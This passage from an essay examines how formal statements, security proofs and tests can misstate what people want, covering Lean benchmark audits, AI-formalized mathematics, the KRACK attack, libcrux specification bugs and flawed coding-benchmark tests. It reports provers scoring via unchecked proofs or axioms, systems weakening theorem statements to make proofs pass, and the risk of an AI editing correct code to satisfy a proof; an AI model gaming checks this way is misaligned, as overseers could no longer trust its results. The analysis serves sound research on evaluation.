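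The audit counted each variant separately, so one fault can appear several times and these numbers aren't an error rate. ProverBench alone accounts for 208 of the 398, and it also has 199 findings about axioms. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a prover could "solve" a problem by citing an axiom that asserts the answer. The counts can also miss faults, because the programs can't detect a dropped hypothesis or a missing question unless it leaves a mechanical trace.

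The audit sorts faults into three groups. Fidelity faults arise when someone translates a problem into Lean. Evaluation faults let a prover score without a real proof. In Lean versions before 4.20, for instance, one search command could report success on a proof that the kernel had never checked, and at least three solutions from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this. Maintenance faults come from errors in the source and from changes in Lean and Mathlib after a benchmark's release.

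Ammanamanchi and colleagues group missing hypotheses with missing parts of a problem, and say that such errors usually make the problem easier. Missing parts do, but missing hypotheses usually make it harder. Their leading example is a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the condition that a vector space has finite dimension. They say the result needs that condition, but the more general Lean version is also true, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement.

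A faulty theorem statement lowers a prover's score if it is unprovable and raises it if it is weaker than the intended theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with certified faults, all unprovable as written. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had solved none of the originals but solved three of the corrected versions, and Kimina-Prover-8B went from none to two. The provers did worse on a corrected version of ProofNet that repaired some of its weak statements. A benchmark can have both kinds of fault, so a prover's overall score may look reasonable even when many of the statements are wrong.

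Human review reduces these faults but does not eliminate them. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements from research mathematics, started at Google DeepMind. People who know both Lean and the relevant field review every contribution. The maintainers have fixed 291 unfaithful statements, and at least 83% of those were translation errors, where the original text was accurate and explicit. A later audit of 100 statements found 14 unfaithful ones. Seven differed slightly in meaning from the intended problem but were no easier, four were unprovable, and three were too weak.

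### Statements that change to fit the proof

A faithful statement can change while an AI is trying to prove it. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li et al., 2026) describes a system that converts whole research papers into Lean. AI agents translate each definition and theorem, other agents compare the translations with the paper, and the system then fixes the statements before the search for proofs begins. If the search keeps failing and the planning agent decides that an assumption is missing, the system may add that assumption to the statement.

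Sometimes adding an assumption is correct, because the paper made it a few pages earlier. In other cases the new assumption is a key fact the proof was supposed to establish. Bai and colleagues therefore had experts compare the statements with the papers after the proofs were finished. The system had processed 20 papers on mathematical optimization, and every Lean project compiled without gaps. The experts found 21 of 494 items unfaithful to the papers.

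Even a 4% fault rate can matter, because a paper had about 25 items on average and its main theorem may rest on many of them. If the faults had fallen at random, about two thirds of the papers would have contained at least one. Only seven papers did, because the faults were concentrated. In one paper, six of the 24 items were wrong.

*An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) gives a first-hand account of the same problem. Its author asked GPT-5.6-Sol to formalize nearly the whole paper, and the model worked continuously for eight days. On the second day it found and repaired gaps in two of the paper's arguments that several AI reviews had missed. But at the end of the eight days, the code for two branches of the main theorem still relied on hypotheses that the paper did not make, so it did not yet prove the theorem as stated in the paper.

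Sometimes the code doesn't attempt the main theorem. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind Xena, examined the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 290 of the theorems come with Lean code, and in about 38 of those cases the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open in commutative algebra since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean file is instead Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself.

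OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard suspects the company published before some formalizations were finished. But a reader who sees a Lean file beside a paper could easily assume that the file proves the result in the paper's title. Buzzard also warns that for many of these papers nobody has yet compared the Lean statement with the informal one, though he has no reason to expect mismatches.

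### Thousands of lines of definitions

*OEIS Open* (2026) tests AI systems on conjectures about integer sequences. It considers the risk of a wrong formal statement fairly low because a reader can quickly check a statement about whole numbers. Its conjectures mostly involve integers and elementary operations, not objects that depend on long chains of definitions.

Buzzard reports that a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib lacks several of the concepts it needs. A mistake in any relevant definition would change what the Lean statement means, even if its final line looked correct.

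The company Axiom has a formal proof of a theorem that poses the same difficulty, the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem is that each one belongs to a known infinite family or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. According to Xena, the file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean code, of which about 5,600 hold the definitions that matter. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He says by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it.

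This argument is reasonable, though it sounds circular. If the code's definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The statement would then be false, and a sound kernel would not accept a proof of it. A proof is therefore strong evidence that the list leaves nothing out.

A checked proof that every finite simple group is on the list is much weaker evidence that the list has nothing extra than that it is complete. If the definition of an entry were loose enough to let in other groups, the theorem would still be true and might be easier to prove. A definition so loose that every group satisfied it would make the theorem trivial, and someone would probably notice how short the proof was. A smaller mistake in the definition of one sporadic group could go unnoticed, because the proof would still need to handle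 all the other cases.

How much a proof adds to confidence in a statement also depends on how hard the theorem is to prove. Suppose that before any proof exists, a statement has an 80% chance of being faithful, a 15% chance of being false and a 5% chance of being too weak. Suppose also that the prover always succeeds if the statement is too weak and succeeds half the time if it is faithful. A proof rules out the false case, and the chance that the statement is unfaithful falls from 20% to about 11%. If the prover would succeed on a faithful statement only once in 100 tries, a proof instead raises that chance to about 86%.

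Buzzard's argument therefore works well for the classification, which mathematicians had already proved by hand, but badly for a famous open problem, especially one with an unexpectedly short proof.

### The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean code

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a smooth flow can blow up, meaning that it develops infinite speeds in a finite time, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The company released a long paper and a Lean formalization.

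The Lean code shows that the theorem is true. There is also good reason to trust the statement, because OpenAI took one that was already in the public collection rather than writing its own to fit the proof. *Formal Conjectures* reports that OpenAI changed only things like imports and notation.

Whether the code also confirms the argument in the written paper is a separate question. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds places where they differ. One difference concerns the equation Nφ = F, where N is a derivative in a fixed direction and φ and F are periodic in two dimensions. Lemma 8.6 of the written paper bounds the solution φ and its first m derivatives by a constant times the size of F and its first m + 4 derivatives, but the closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5 derivatives of F.

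The extra derivative comes from how the Lean proof bounds a sum. F can be written as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by another factor of about |k|ᵐ. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its wave at frequency k has size at most about 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴ before these steps and 1/|k|³ after them. In two dimensions these terms have a finite sum because the exponent is greater than 2. The Lean proof uses 1/|k|⁴ instead, so it needs one more derivative.

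Either bound may be enough for the final theorem, though the paper's is stronger because it assumes less about F. The calculation suggests that the paper's bound is correct, but the theorem that Bastounis and colleagues examined does not prove it.

They found a larger difference in a bound on the fluid's pressure. The paper's bound uses one measure of the velocity, while the Lean bound also involves the velocity's rate of change in space, and neither bound obviously implies the other. The paper's proof cites a standard theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof is longer but needs only a simpler case of that theorem.

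An AI need not preserve a written argument if its only task is to prove the final statement in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of this fact, based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version of the argument. The factorization is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, while the polynomial equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, but the written one was still wrong.

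Bastounis and colleagues say that readers should review OpenAI's written proof as carefully as any other paper, and this seems right. They do not claim that the proof is wrong. Someone who only wants to know whether blow-up can happen can rely on the Lean code, but someone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in another paper needs to check its written proof, because the final theorem can be correct even if a step in the written argument is wrong.

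### Which problem was meant

*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) lists the Navier–Stokes result as restricted to the version with an outside force. Many people who hear of the problem imagine a fluid with no such force acting on it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for the problem. Its official text lists four statements and asks for a proof of any one. Under statements A and B, a smooth flow without a force always stays smooth. They differ only in whether the fluid fills all of space or repeats periodically. Under statements C and D, there is some smooth starting flow and some smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts for all time. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI's theorem establishes C and D.

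The result therefore answers the question in the official text. It doesn't decide A or B, because a fluid that blows up under a well-chosen force might stay smooth without one. A blow-up with no force would contradict A or B and also prove C or D, since a force of zero is a smooth force.

The Clay problem has a careful official text, but many other problems exist only in a few lines written decades ago. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems scattered through his papers, and Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system on the 700 that the site then listed as open. Mathematicians could grade 200 of its answers as right or wrong. They judged 63 technically correct, but only 13 of these addressed the problem Erdős intended.

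The other 50 answers were valid but solved problems nobody had intended, often trivial ones. They were written in ordinary language, so Lean's conventions did not cause the mismatch. Most often, the system had chosen the wrong meaning for a technical term because nobody had given it the definitions from Bloom's site. Sometimes the site or Erdős had left something out. For problem 75, the system solved a substantial question exactly as the site and Erdős's paper stated it, and only outside experts recognized that Erdős had misstated his problem. Lean's kernel would have accepted a formal proof of any of these 50 answers.

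In late 2025 Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, found a short Lean proof of Erdős Problem 124 without help, after Boris Alexeev gave it the formal statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call that statement a misformalization. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, Bloom suggests instead that Erdős may have miswritten the version that Aristotle solved. He says it was the easier of two versions Erdős had asked, and that Erdős had published it in two fairly obscure problem collections. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result.

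Bloom's account is more convincing because he compared the statement with what Erdős wrote. The Lean file did contain a separate mistake, an unintended extra hypothesis, but *Formal Conjectures* notes that Aristotle's proof never used it. The proof therefore correctly solved a problem that Erdős had posed in print, though perhaps not the one he had in mind.

People settled the meaning of Erdős problem 728 only after an AI had solved one version of it. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the problem's text on the website was vague when Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle on 4 January 2026, and it wasn't clear that Aristotle had solved the version Erdős intended. Participants in the site's forum agreed on which version should count as the problem, and the next day Barreto had GPT-5.2 Pro extend the argument to that version.

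When a problem can be read in several ways, choosing a version after seeing a solution makes it tempting to pick the one that has just been solved. The benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) avoids this by choosing beforehand. Its creators picked the version that best captured the spirit of the original, usually the hardest one.

Writing a problem in Lean can also improve the original statement. Problem 978 asked whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. People trying to formalize it found that it needed several more conditions. One excludes polynomials whose values are all divisible by the (k − 2)th power of the same prime, since for those the answer is obviously no. Bloom's site now includes those conditions in the problem.

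## Security properties and the attacks they leave out

A security property is much harder to specify than a sorting contract, which describes what a program should do with a list. The security property describes what must never happen, so its author has to allow for every possible attacker, including those who use attacks nobody has thought of yet.

To make a security claim precise enough to check, someone has to specify P, B and H in the sentence "No attacker with powers P can cause harm B, as long as the assumptions H are true." The powers P, called the *attacker model*, are what an attacker can see and do. B is harm to whatever needs protecting, such as the secrecy of a message. H covers the hardware and mathematics that the system depends on. If P or B omits something that matters, the specification is too weak. If H is false, the proof is still valid but doesn't apply to the real system.

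Cryptographers usually make P generous. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the most common model for studying ciphers such as AES, which encrypts much of the world's data. The attacker can have any texts encrypted with the secret key and see the results. One attack that Anthropic improved, on AES cut to 7 of its 10 rounds, assumes 2¹⁰⁵ chosen texts. No real attacker could get that many, but a cipher that resists such an attacker also resists anyone with fewer texts. Even a generous P doesn't cover a kind of power that the model leaves out.

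### The WPA2 handshake

In 2017 every protected Wi-Fi network relied on the four-way handshake, a procedure in the WPA2 standard that lets a device and an access point agree on a fresh session key. Researchers proved it secure in 2005, and nobody found a weakness in it for 14 years after its introduction. Then Vanhoef showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* how to decrypt traffic on networks that used it.

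The handshake has four messages:

1. The access point sends the device a random number.
2. The device picks its own random number, computes the session key from both numbers and a shared secret, and sends its number back.
3. The access point computes the same key and confirms.
4. The device acknowledges this, then installs the key and starts encrypting.

If message 4 gets lost, the access point sends message 3 again. The device then installs the same key a second time, which resets the counter that numbers its packets. An attacker between the two can cause this by blocking message 4. Vanhoef got into that position by cloning the access point on another radio channel. The clone had to use the real access point's hardware address because both sides mix their addresses into the key.

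Resetting the counter is dangerous because it makes the cipher reuse the random-looking bits that hide each packet. The cipher generates this stream of bits from the key and the packet number, then adds it to the packet bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose the stream is 0110 and the packet is 1010, so the encrypted packet is 1100. After a reset, a new packet 0011 gets the same stream and becomes 0101. Adding the two encrypted packets cancels the stream and leaves 1001, the sum of the two originals. Anyone who can guess the first packet can then work out the second. Cryptographers call a number like this packet counter a *nonce*, because the cipher must use each value only once with a given key.

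The 2005 proof correctly established that the session key stays private and that each side is talking to the right partner. Vanhoef's attack doesn't reveal the key or let anyone impersonate either side in the handshake. But the proof did not model when a device installs the key, so it did not cover installing the key twice.

Researchers had also proved the cipher secure, on the condition that no nonce repeats under the same key. Nobody had proved that the handshake met this condition. If the cipher and the handshake had been methods in one Dafny program, the verifier would have required a proof of the cipher's precondition wherever the handshake code called it. Because the proofs were separate and covered different parts of a standard, no tool checked whether the condition held. Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, a post from a formal verification company, likewise stresses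 that the proofs covered only portions of the protocol.

Windows and iOS were safer because they violated the standard. They ignored repeated copies of message 3, which protected them from this attack, though a related attack on the handshake for group keys still worked. An attempt to prove that they followed the standard would have failed. A widely used Linux client installed a key made entirely of zeros the second time, apparently because the standard suggested erasing parts of the key from memory after installing it.

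### Time and arithmetic

An attacker can often observe more than a program's answers. Suppose a program compares a guessed password with the real one, character by character, and stops at the first difference. Its contract requires it to return "yes" exactly when the two match, and it meets this contract for every input.

For a password of eight lowercase letters, an attacker who sees only "yes" or "no" may need 26⁸ guesses, about 209 billion. An attacker with an accurate clock can try all 26 first letters, keep the one that takes slightly longer to reject, and move on to the second letter. That takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 different guesses, though the attacker may have to repeat each one many times to average out random delays. The proof still holds during this attack, which uses a *side channel*, a way for information to leak other than through the program's intended output.

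To prevent timing leaks, a specification should require that two runs take the same time if they differ only in the secret and give the same answer. A stricter postcondition on the answer would not help, because an ordinary contract applies to one run at a time and does not cover how long it takes. In practice, cryptographers write *constant-time* code, in which secrets do not affect which branch the program takes or which memory addresses it reads.

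Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, warns that a clever compiler may turn constant-time code into code that branches on secrets. Karthikeyan Bhargavan is the chief research scientist at Cryspen, which develops verified cryptographic software. Cryspen tries to limit the problem through careful coding but offers no proof about side channels in the compiled program, and Bhargavan asks anyone seriously worried about such attacks to talk to the company first. Tools such as Jasmin and Vale can rule out some side channels in assembly code, which is much closer to what the processor runs.

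A computer's arithmetic can also differ from the arithmetic in a proof. *Differential privacy* protects people in a data set by adding random noise to published statistics, so that a result reveals very little about any one person. Textbook proofs treat the noise as a real number with unlimited precision, but computers normally use floating-point numbers, which have gaps between them. Because of the gaps, some noisy results are possible if the true answer is 10 but impossible if it is 11, so a single published number can reveal information that the noise was meant to hide.

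Slides by Lean's developers mention an attack of this kind by Ilya Mironov. They also describe SampCert, a project that proves properties of noise generators that produce whole numbers instead. SampCert has more than 12,000 lines of Lean proofs, and Amazon uses it in a commercial service.

### The verification boundary

Every verified system has a *verification boundary*, the line between code covered by checked proofs and code that people trust without them. A user who doesn't know where the boundary is may assume that the proofs cover everything. In 2026 there was a bitter dispute over this issue in libcrux, Cryspen's main cryptographic library.

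*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code and four in verified specifications and proofs. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic code. Symbolic Software and Cryspen (called "CE Labs" in the paper) have accused each other of bad faith, but the technical findings are specific enough to judge separately from that dispute.

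One of the nine is nonce reuse, the same problem as in WPA2. hpke-rs calculates a nonce for each message from a counter. According to OSV's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, the counter had only 32 bits, so it silently returned to zero after 2³² operations (about 4.3 billion). A server sending 10,000 messages a second under one key would start reusing nonces after five days. The entry rates the flaw as critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

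Another flaw let an attacker force the shared secret to be zero by sending a specially chosen public key. A third caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal because code for some platforms handled byte order incorrectly. In a fourth case, one malformed message could crash the program because the correct error handling was commented out.

In an essay that appeared a week after Symbolic Software published the first of these findings, Bhargavan says that not all of libcrux is verified. For the verified modules, the proofs cover runtime safety (the program won't crash or misuse memory) and functional correctness (it computes what the specification requires). Users still have to trust the Rust compiler, the proof language F*, the tool that translates Rust into F*, and hand-written code around the verified parts. Bhargavan had introduced the byte-order bug in a fallback that his test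 machines never ran.

He also describes the longer record of an older library called HACL*, which contains about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect it to different platforms. Over nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, while users more often found bugs in the connecting code. Since that code makes up little more than 1% of the total, this is good evidence that the proofs prevented many bugs in the rest, and a reason to test the unverified code especially thoroughly.

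Bhargavan's account is careful, but Cryspen's marketing was less so. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) quotes the company as offering "the highest level of assurance". Libcrux's documentation is headed "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library", but Cryspen's *Security Policy*, below that heading, says the library is still a pre-release version. Most people would read the heading and not the list of verified modules.

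### A wrong constant in the specification

Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code and invited people to report one. In response, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* reported three faults in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM. ML-KEM is a standard method for agreeing on secret keys, and it should resist quantum computers.

ML-KEM uses whole numbers from 0 to 3,328, and compresses some of them to d bits to save space. Decompression takes a d-bit number x back to roughly where it came from, by computing 3329·x/2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. A program that only has whole-number division, which always rounds down, can get the same result by first adding half the divisor. The divisor is 2ᵈ, so the correct formula is:

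⌊(3329·x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

The brackets mean "round down". Cryspen's specification instead had:

⌊(3329·x + 1664) / 2ᵈ⌋

The number 1664 is correct for compression, which divides by 3329, and Symbolic Software concludes that the author used it for decompression too. For d = 1 and x = 1, the standard gives (3329 + 1)/2 = 1665. The specification gives (3329 + 1664)/2 = 2496.5, which rounds down to 2496.

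| d | x | Standard | Faulty specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1665 | 2496 |
| 4 | 1 | 208 | 312 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The formulas disagree on every input for four of the five values of d that ML-KEM uses (1, 4, 5 and 10), although Symbolic Software says this of all five. For d = 11, the constants 1664 and 1024 are close enough that the formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs.

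The mistake would matter most for d = 1, where x is one bit of the message. Compression maps numbers from 833 to 2496 to 1 and all others to 0. The standard decompresses the bits 0 and 1 to 0 and 1665, far from these limits, because ML-KEM deliberately adds small random errors that the receiver must be able to remove. The faulty specification decompresses them to 832 and 2496, where a random error of +1 flips either bit. Without the random errors, both numbers still compress to the right bit, so a simple test that decompressed a bit and compressed it again would have passed.

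The Rust program had the correct constant. Its contract referred to the faulty specification, so any attempt to prove that the two matched should have failed, and someone would then have looked for the reason. But the build settings *admitted* the module containing this proof, so F* accepted its claims without checking them. Cryspen's status document still listed the module as fully verified. The specification had contained the wrong constant since it was first written in August 2024.

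The program returns 1665 where the specification requires 2496, so no one could have completed the proof without changing one of them. Symbolic Software argues that even complete proofs would only have shown the program correct against the wrong definition, but this program does not satisfy that definition. A careful programmer would compare the program and the specification with the standard, but an AI told to make the proof pass might change the correct program.

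The second fault was in encryption. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials quickly by converting them into a different form, and it must convert the result back before adding ordinary polynomials to it. The specification omitted this reverse conversion in one of two similar steps. The Rust code and the English comment beside it both included the conversion, but the formal postcondition repeated the specification's mistake.

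The third fault was a false lemma, a smaller statement used in a larger proof. According to the lemma, a function that reads 12-bit numbers, from 0 to 4,095, returns only numbers that fit in one bit. Someone had apparently copied it from the one-bit version of the function. By default, the build skipped the checks on slow modules, including this one. Symbolic Software found no automated run that turned those checks on, although Bhargavan had written that every change must pass verification again before it enters the library.

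Kobeissi's paper adds a fourth fault, a wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA, a digital signature standard. Some proofs about code for particular Intel processors used this specification as an axiom, so they were unsound.

Bhargavan's claim about the verified code is partly right. In the first two cases the program did what the ML-KEM standard requires, and the third was a false claim about the program rather than an error in it. But the proofs did not ensure this, because F* never checked them. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, and reports that the two projects differed greatly in how they documented their proofs and whether they ran them automatically. In a second paper, *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi argues that the translation from Rust to F* can itself lose details that matter for security.

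### Attacking a verified compression library

The main theorem of lean-zip, the zlib conversion described earlier, is that decompressing compressed data returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation because an AI agent based on Claude might give up early if it knew the code was verified. The agent then *fuzzed* the library, running it on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes.

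Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and made 105,823,818 executions. The agent also wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, which is impressive for a kind of software with a long history of them. But the main theorem doesn't explain most of this result, because it doesn't cover memory. Lean's type system and automatic memory management prevent many of these errors in any Lean program, verified or not.

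The agent did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in lean-zip's archive parser, which nobody had written any theorems about. A ZIP archive lists how much compressed data it contains, and the parser used this number without comparing it with the size of the file. A 156-byte file could list several billion gigabytes of data, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, using the extra 24 for its own records. On a 64-bit machine, numbers wrap around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file causes a program to request n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes but allows the program to read far more data into that space, overwriting whatever is next in memory. Every version of Lean up to that point had this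 bug. It was not in the kernel, so it didn't cast doubt on the proofs, but a Lean program with a correct proof could still corrupt its own memory when run.

Recall that two functions which copy their input unchanged would also satisfy the main theorem. In Lean, each takes one line:

```
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data

def decompress (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok data
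```

The label `ok` indicates success. Lean can confirm that the pair meets the theorem just by unfolding the definitions, so this theorem alone is not enough to judge lean-zip. The library's code does compress, and its proofs also cover parts of the real file format.

For security, the more serious gap is that the theorem only covers files that lean-zip's own compressor produced. An attacker would write a malicious file by hand, and the theorem doesn't limit what the decompressor returns for it. The theorem would still hold if the decompressor turned a tiny malicious file into a gigabyte of meaningless data.

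A later version of the theorem, in the slides by Lean's developers, replaces the one-gigabyte limit with a maximum output size that the caller chooses. This would be a natural defence against such files, but the theorem only guarantees that data within the maximum comes back intact, so a decompressor that ignored the maximum would also satisfy it. The missing property is that the output never exceeds the maximum for any input, including malformed ones.

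### Assumptions about hard problems

Nobody knows how to prove outright that most modern cryptography is secure. Researchers instead prove that breaking a scheme would be at least about as hard as solving a mathematical problem that experts have tried and failed to solve efficiently. They do this by showing how to turn any successful attack on the scheme into a method for solving the problem.

Suppose the proof converts any attack on the scheme into a way to solve X that takes about a thousand (2¹⁰) times as long. If solving X takes at least 2¹²⁸ steps, breaking the scheme takes at least 2¹¹⁸, which is far beyond any computer. If someone then finds a way to solve X in 2⁷⁰ steps, the same proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2⁶⁰ steps, which a wealthy attacker could manage. The theorem is still true, and a proof assistant would still accept it. The hardness of X is therefore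 part of the specification, even though it may appear there only as a one-line hypothesis.

AI systems have started to find better attacks on cryptographic schemes. HAWK is a digital signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST was considering to protect against attacks by quantum computers. Its security depends on the difficulty of the lattice isomorphism problem, which is roughly to determine whether two regular grids of points in many dimensions are the same grid in different positions. Researchers had already proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's grid would allow an attack, but nobody knew whether anyone could find such a symmetry. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours of work, after experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without breaking it.

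For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected work needed to recover the secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which would remove much of its appeal. Researchers found a way to break an earlier NIST candidate, SIKE, completely in an hour on a laptop.

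People can test the HAWK attack by running it to see whether it recovers a key. The attack on shortened AES needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen texts, too many for anyone to run it, and two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, suggests that Lean proofs can help with attacks like this, but that they depend heavily on how the theorem is stated, which human experts often have to check.

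ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two standards in the libcrux dispute, rely on related problems about grids with extra algebraic structure. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a new quantum algorithm for some of these problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says that against the current standards the algorithm needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from feasible. The algorithm matters because it means security would grow much more slowly with key size than people had believed. The group expects improvements to the algorithm but doesn't know whether they will ever threaten the standards in practice.

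CIRG recommends that organizations keep moving to the new standards and design systems that let them replace any one scheme quickly. It also encourages combining schemes that depend on different mathematical problems. If an attacker must break both schemes in the combination, one failed assumption is not enough to expose the data. Further proofs about the code would not give this protection, because a perfect implementation of ML-KEM would be as vulnerable as ML-KEM itself.

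On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and, as the companies put it, "have always existed". They do not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, are unrelated to Anthropic's work on lattices, and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies have not named the algorithms or published their methods. Both plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027.

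Without the names, people outside a small group can't tell which security proofs, if any, relied on an assumption that has now weakened. Verified implementations of the affected algorithms will still pass every check, because the checks only show that the code computes the algorithm correctly.

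## Tests as specifications that can be wrong

Most software has neither a formal contract nor a security proof. Developers run it on chosen inputs and check the results, and their tests are often the only precise record of what the program should do. Someone has to decide which result is right for each input, which software testers call the *oracle problem*. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that researchers have made great progress in generating test inputs automatically, but that testers still need another way to determine whether the outputs are correct.

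The problem is hardest for programs that people write to find an unknown answer, such as a new climate simulation, because nobody knows beforehand what the program should output.

### Where the right answer comes from

Testers get their oracles from several places, and each can misstate what people want:

| Source | What the test requires | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written expected value | The result equals a value someone wrote down | The person miscalculated or misread the request |
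| Older version of the program | The new version gives the same result as the old one | The old version was wrong, or people now want something else |
| General property | Every result has some property, such as being in order | Wrong results can have the property too |
| Relation between runs | The results of several runs fit together | A consistent mistake also fits together |
| Crash | The program doesn't crash | A program can give wrong answers without crashing |

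Even a crash is not always a fault. Barr and colleagues note that it may be the desired behaviour for a system built to find crashes.

When nobody knows the correct output for each input, a test can still check how the outputs of different runs relate. For a program that computes eᵃ, Barr and colleagues suggest checking that eᵃ · e⁻ᵃ = 1, which can be done without knowing the value of, say, e⁰·³. But 2ᵃ · 2⁻ᵃ also equals 1, so a program that used 2 instead of e would pass for every a. A correct program might fail, because rounding can make the product differ slightly from 1.

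General properties have a similar weakness. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how precisely developers can tell an AI what they want, recommends testing properties on thousands of random inputs. Its example checks that a sorting function always returns a list in increasing order. A function that always returned the empty list would pass, just as it satisfied the first sorting contract. It would fail the conventional test that this check is meant to improve on, which expects [1, 2, 3] for the input [1, 3, 2].

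In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Kaner describes oracles as heuristics that help testers make decisions but sometimes point to the wrong ones.

### Asking too little and demanding too much

Suppose someone asks for a function that splits a bill between friends as evenly as possible, in whole cents. This Python function does it:

```
def split(total, people):
    share, left = divmod(total, people)
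    return [share + 1] * left + [share] * (people - left)
```

It gives everyone the same share, rounded down, and then adds one cent each for as many people as there are cents left over. For 100 cents and three people it returns [34, 33, 33]. Here are three possible tests for that input:

```
assert sum(split(100, 3)) == 100
assert split(100, 3) == [34, 33, 33]
assert sorted(split(100, 3)) == [33, 33, 34]
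```

| Test | [34, 33, 33] | [33, 33, 34] | [100, 0, 0] | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shares add up to 100 | accepts | accepts | accepts | too weak |
| Exactly [34, 33, 33] | accepts | rejects | rejects | too strong |
| The same shares in any order | accepts | accepts | rejects | none |

The first test would pass a function that always charges the whole bill to the first person, no matter how many bills it is run on. The second test rejects a correct function that charges the extra cent to the last person instead of the first, although the request didn't specify who should pay it.

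If the person did want the first friend to pay the extra cent, the second test would be right and the request incomplete. A programmer who sees only the request has to guess, but asking the person would settle it. Lahiri describes a tool for asking such questions through tests.

### Flawed tests in coding benchmarks

Many coding benchmarks give an AI model a written task and then judge its program with hidden tests, so a faulty test changes the model's score.

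SWE-bench, one of the best-known coding benchmarks, takes its tasks from problems that developers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. Tests from the project then check whether the patch solves the problem without breaking anything else. Some of these tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 tasks, three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

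Many faults survived this review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
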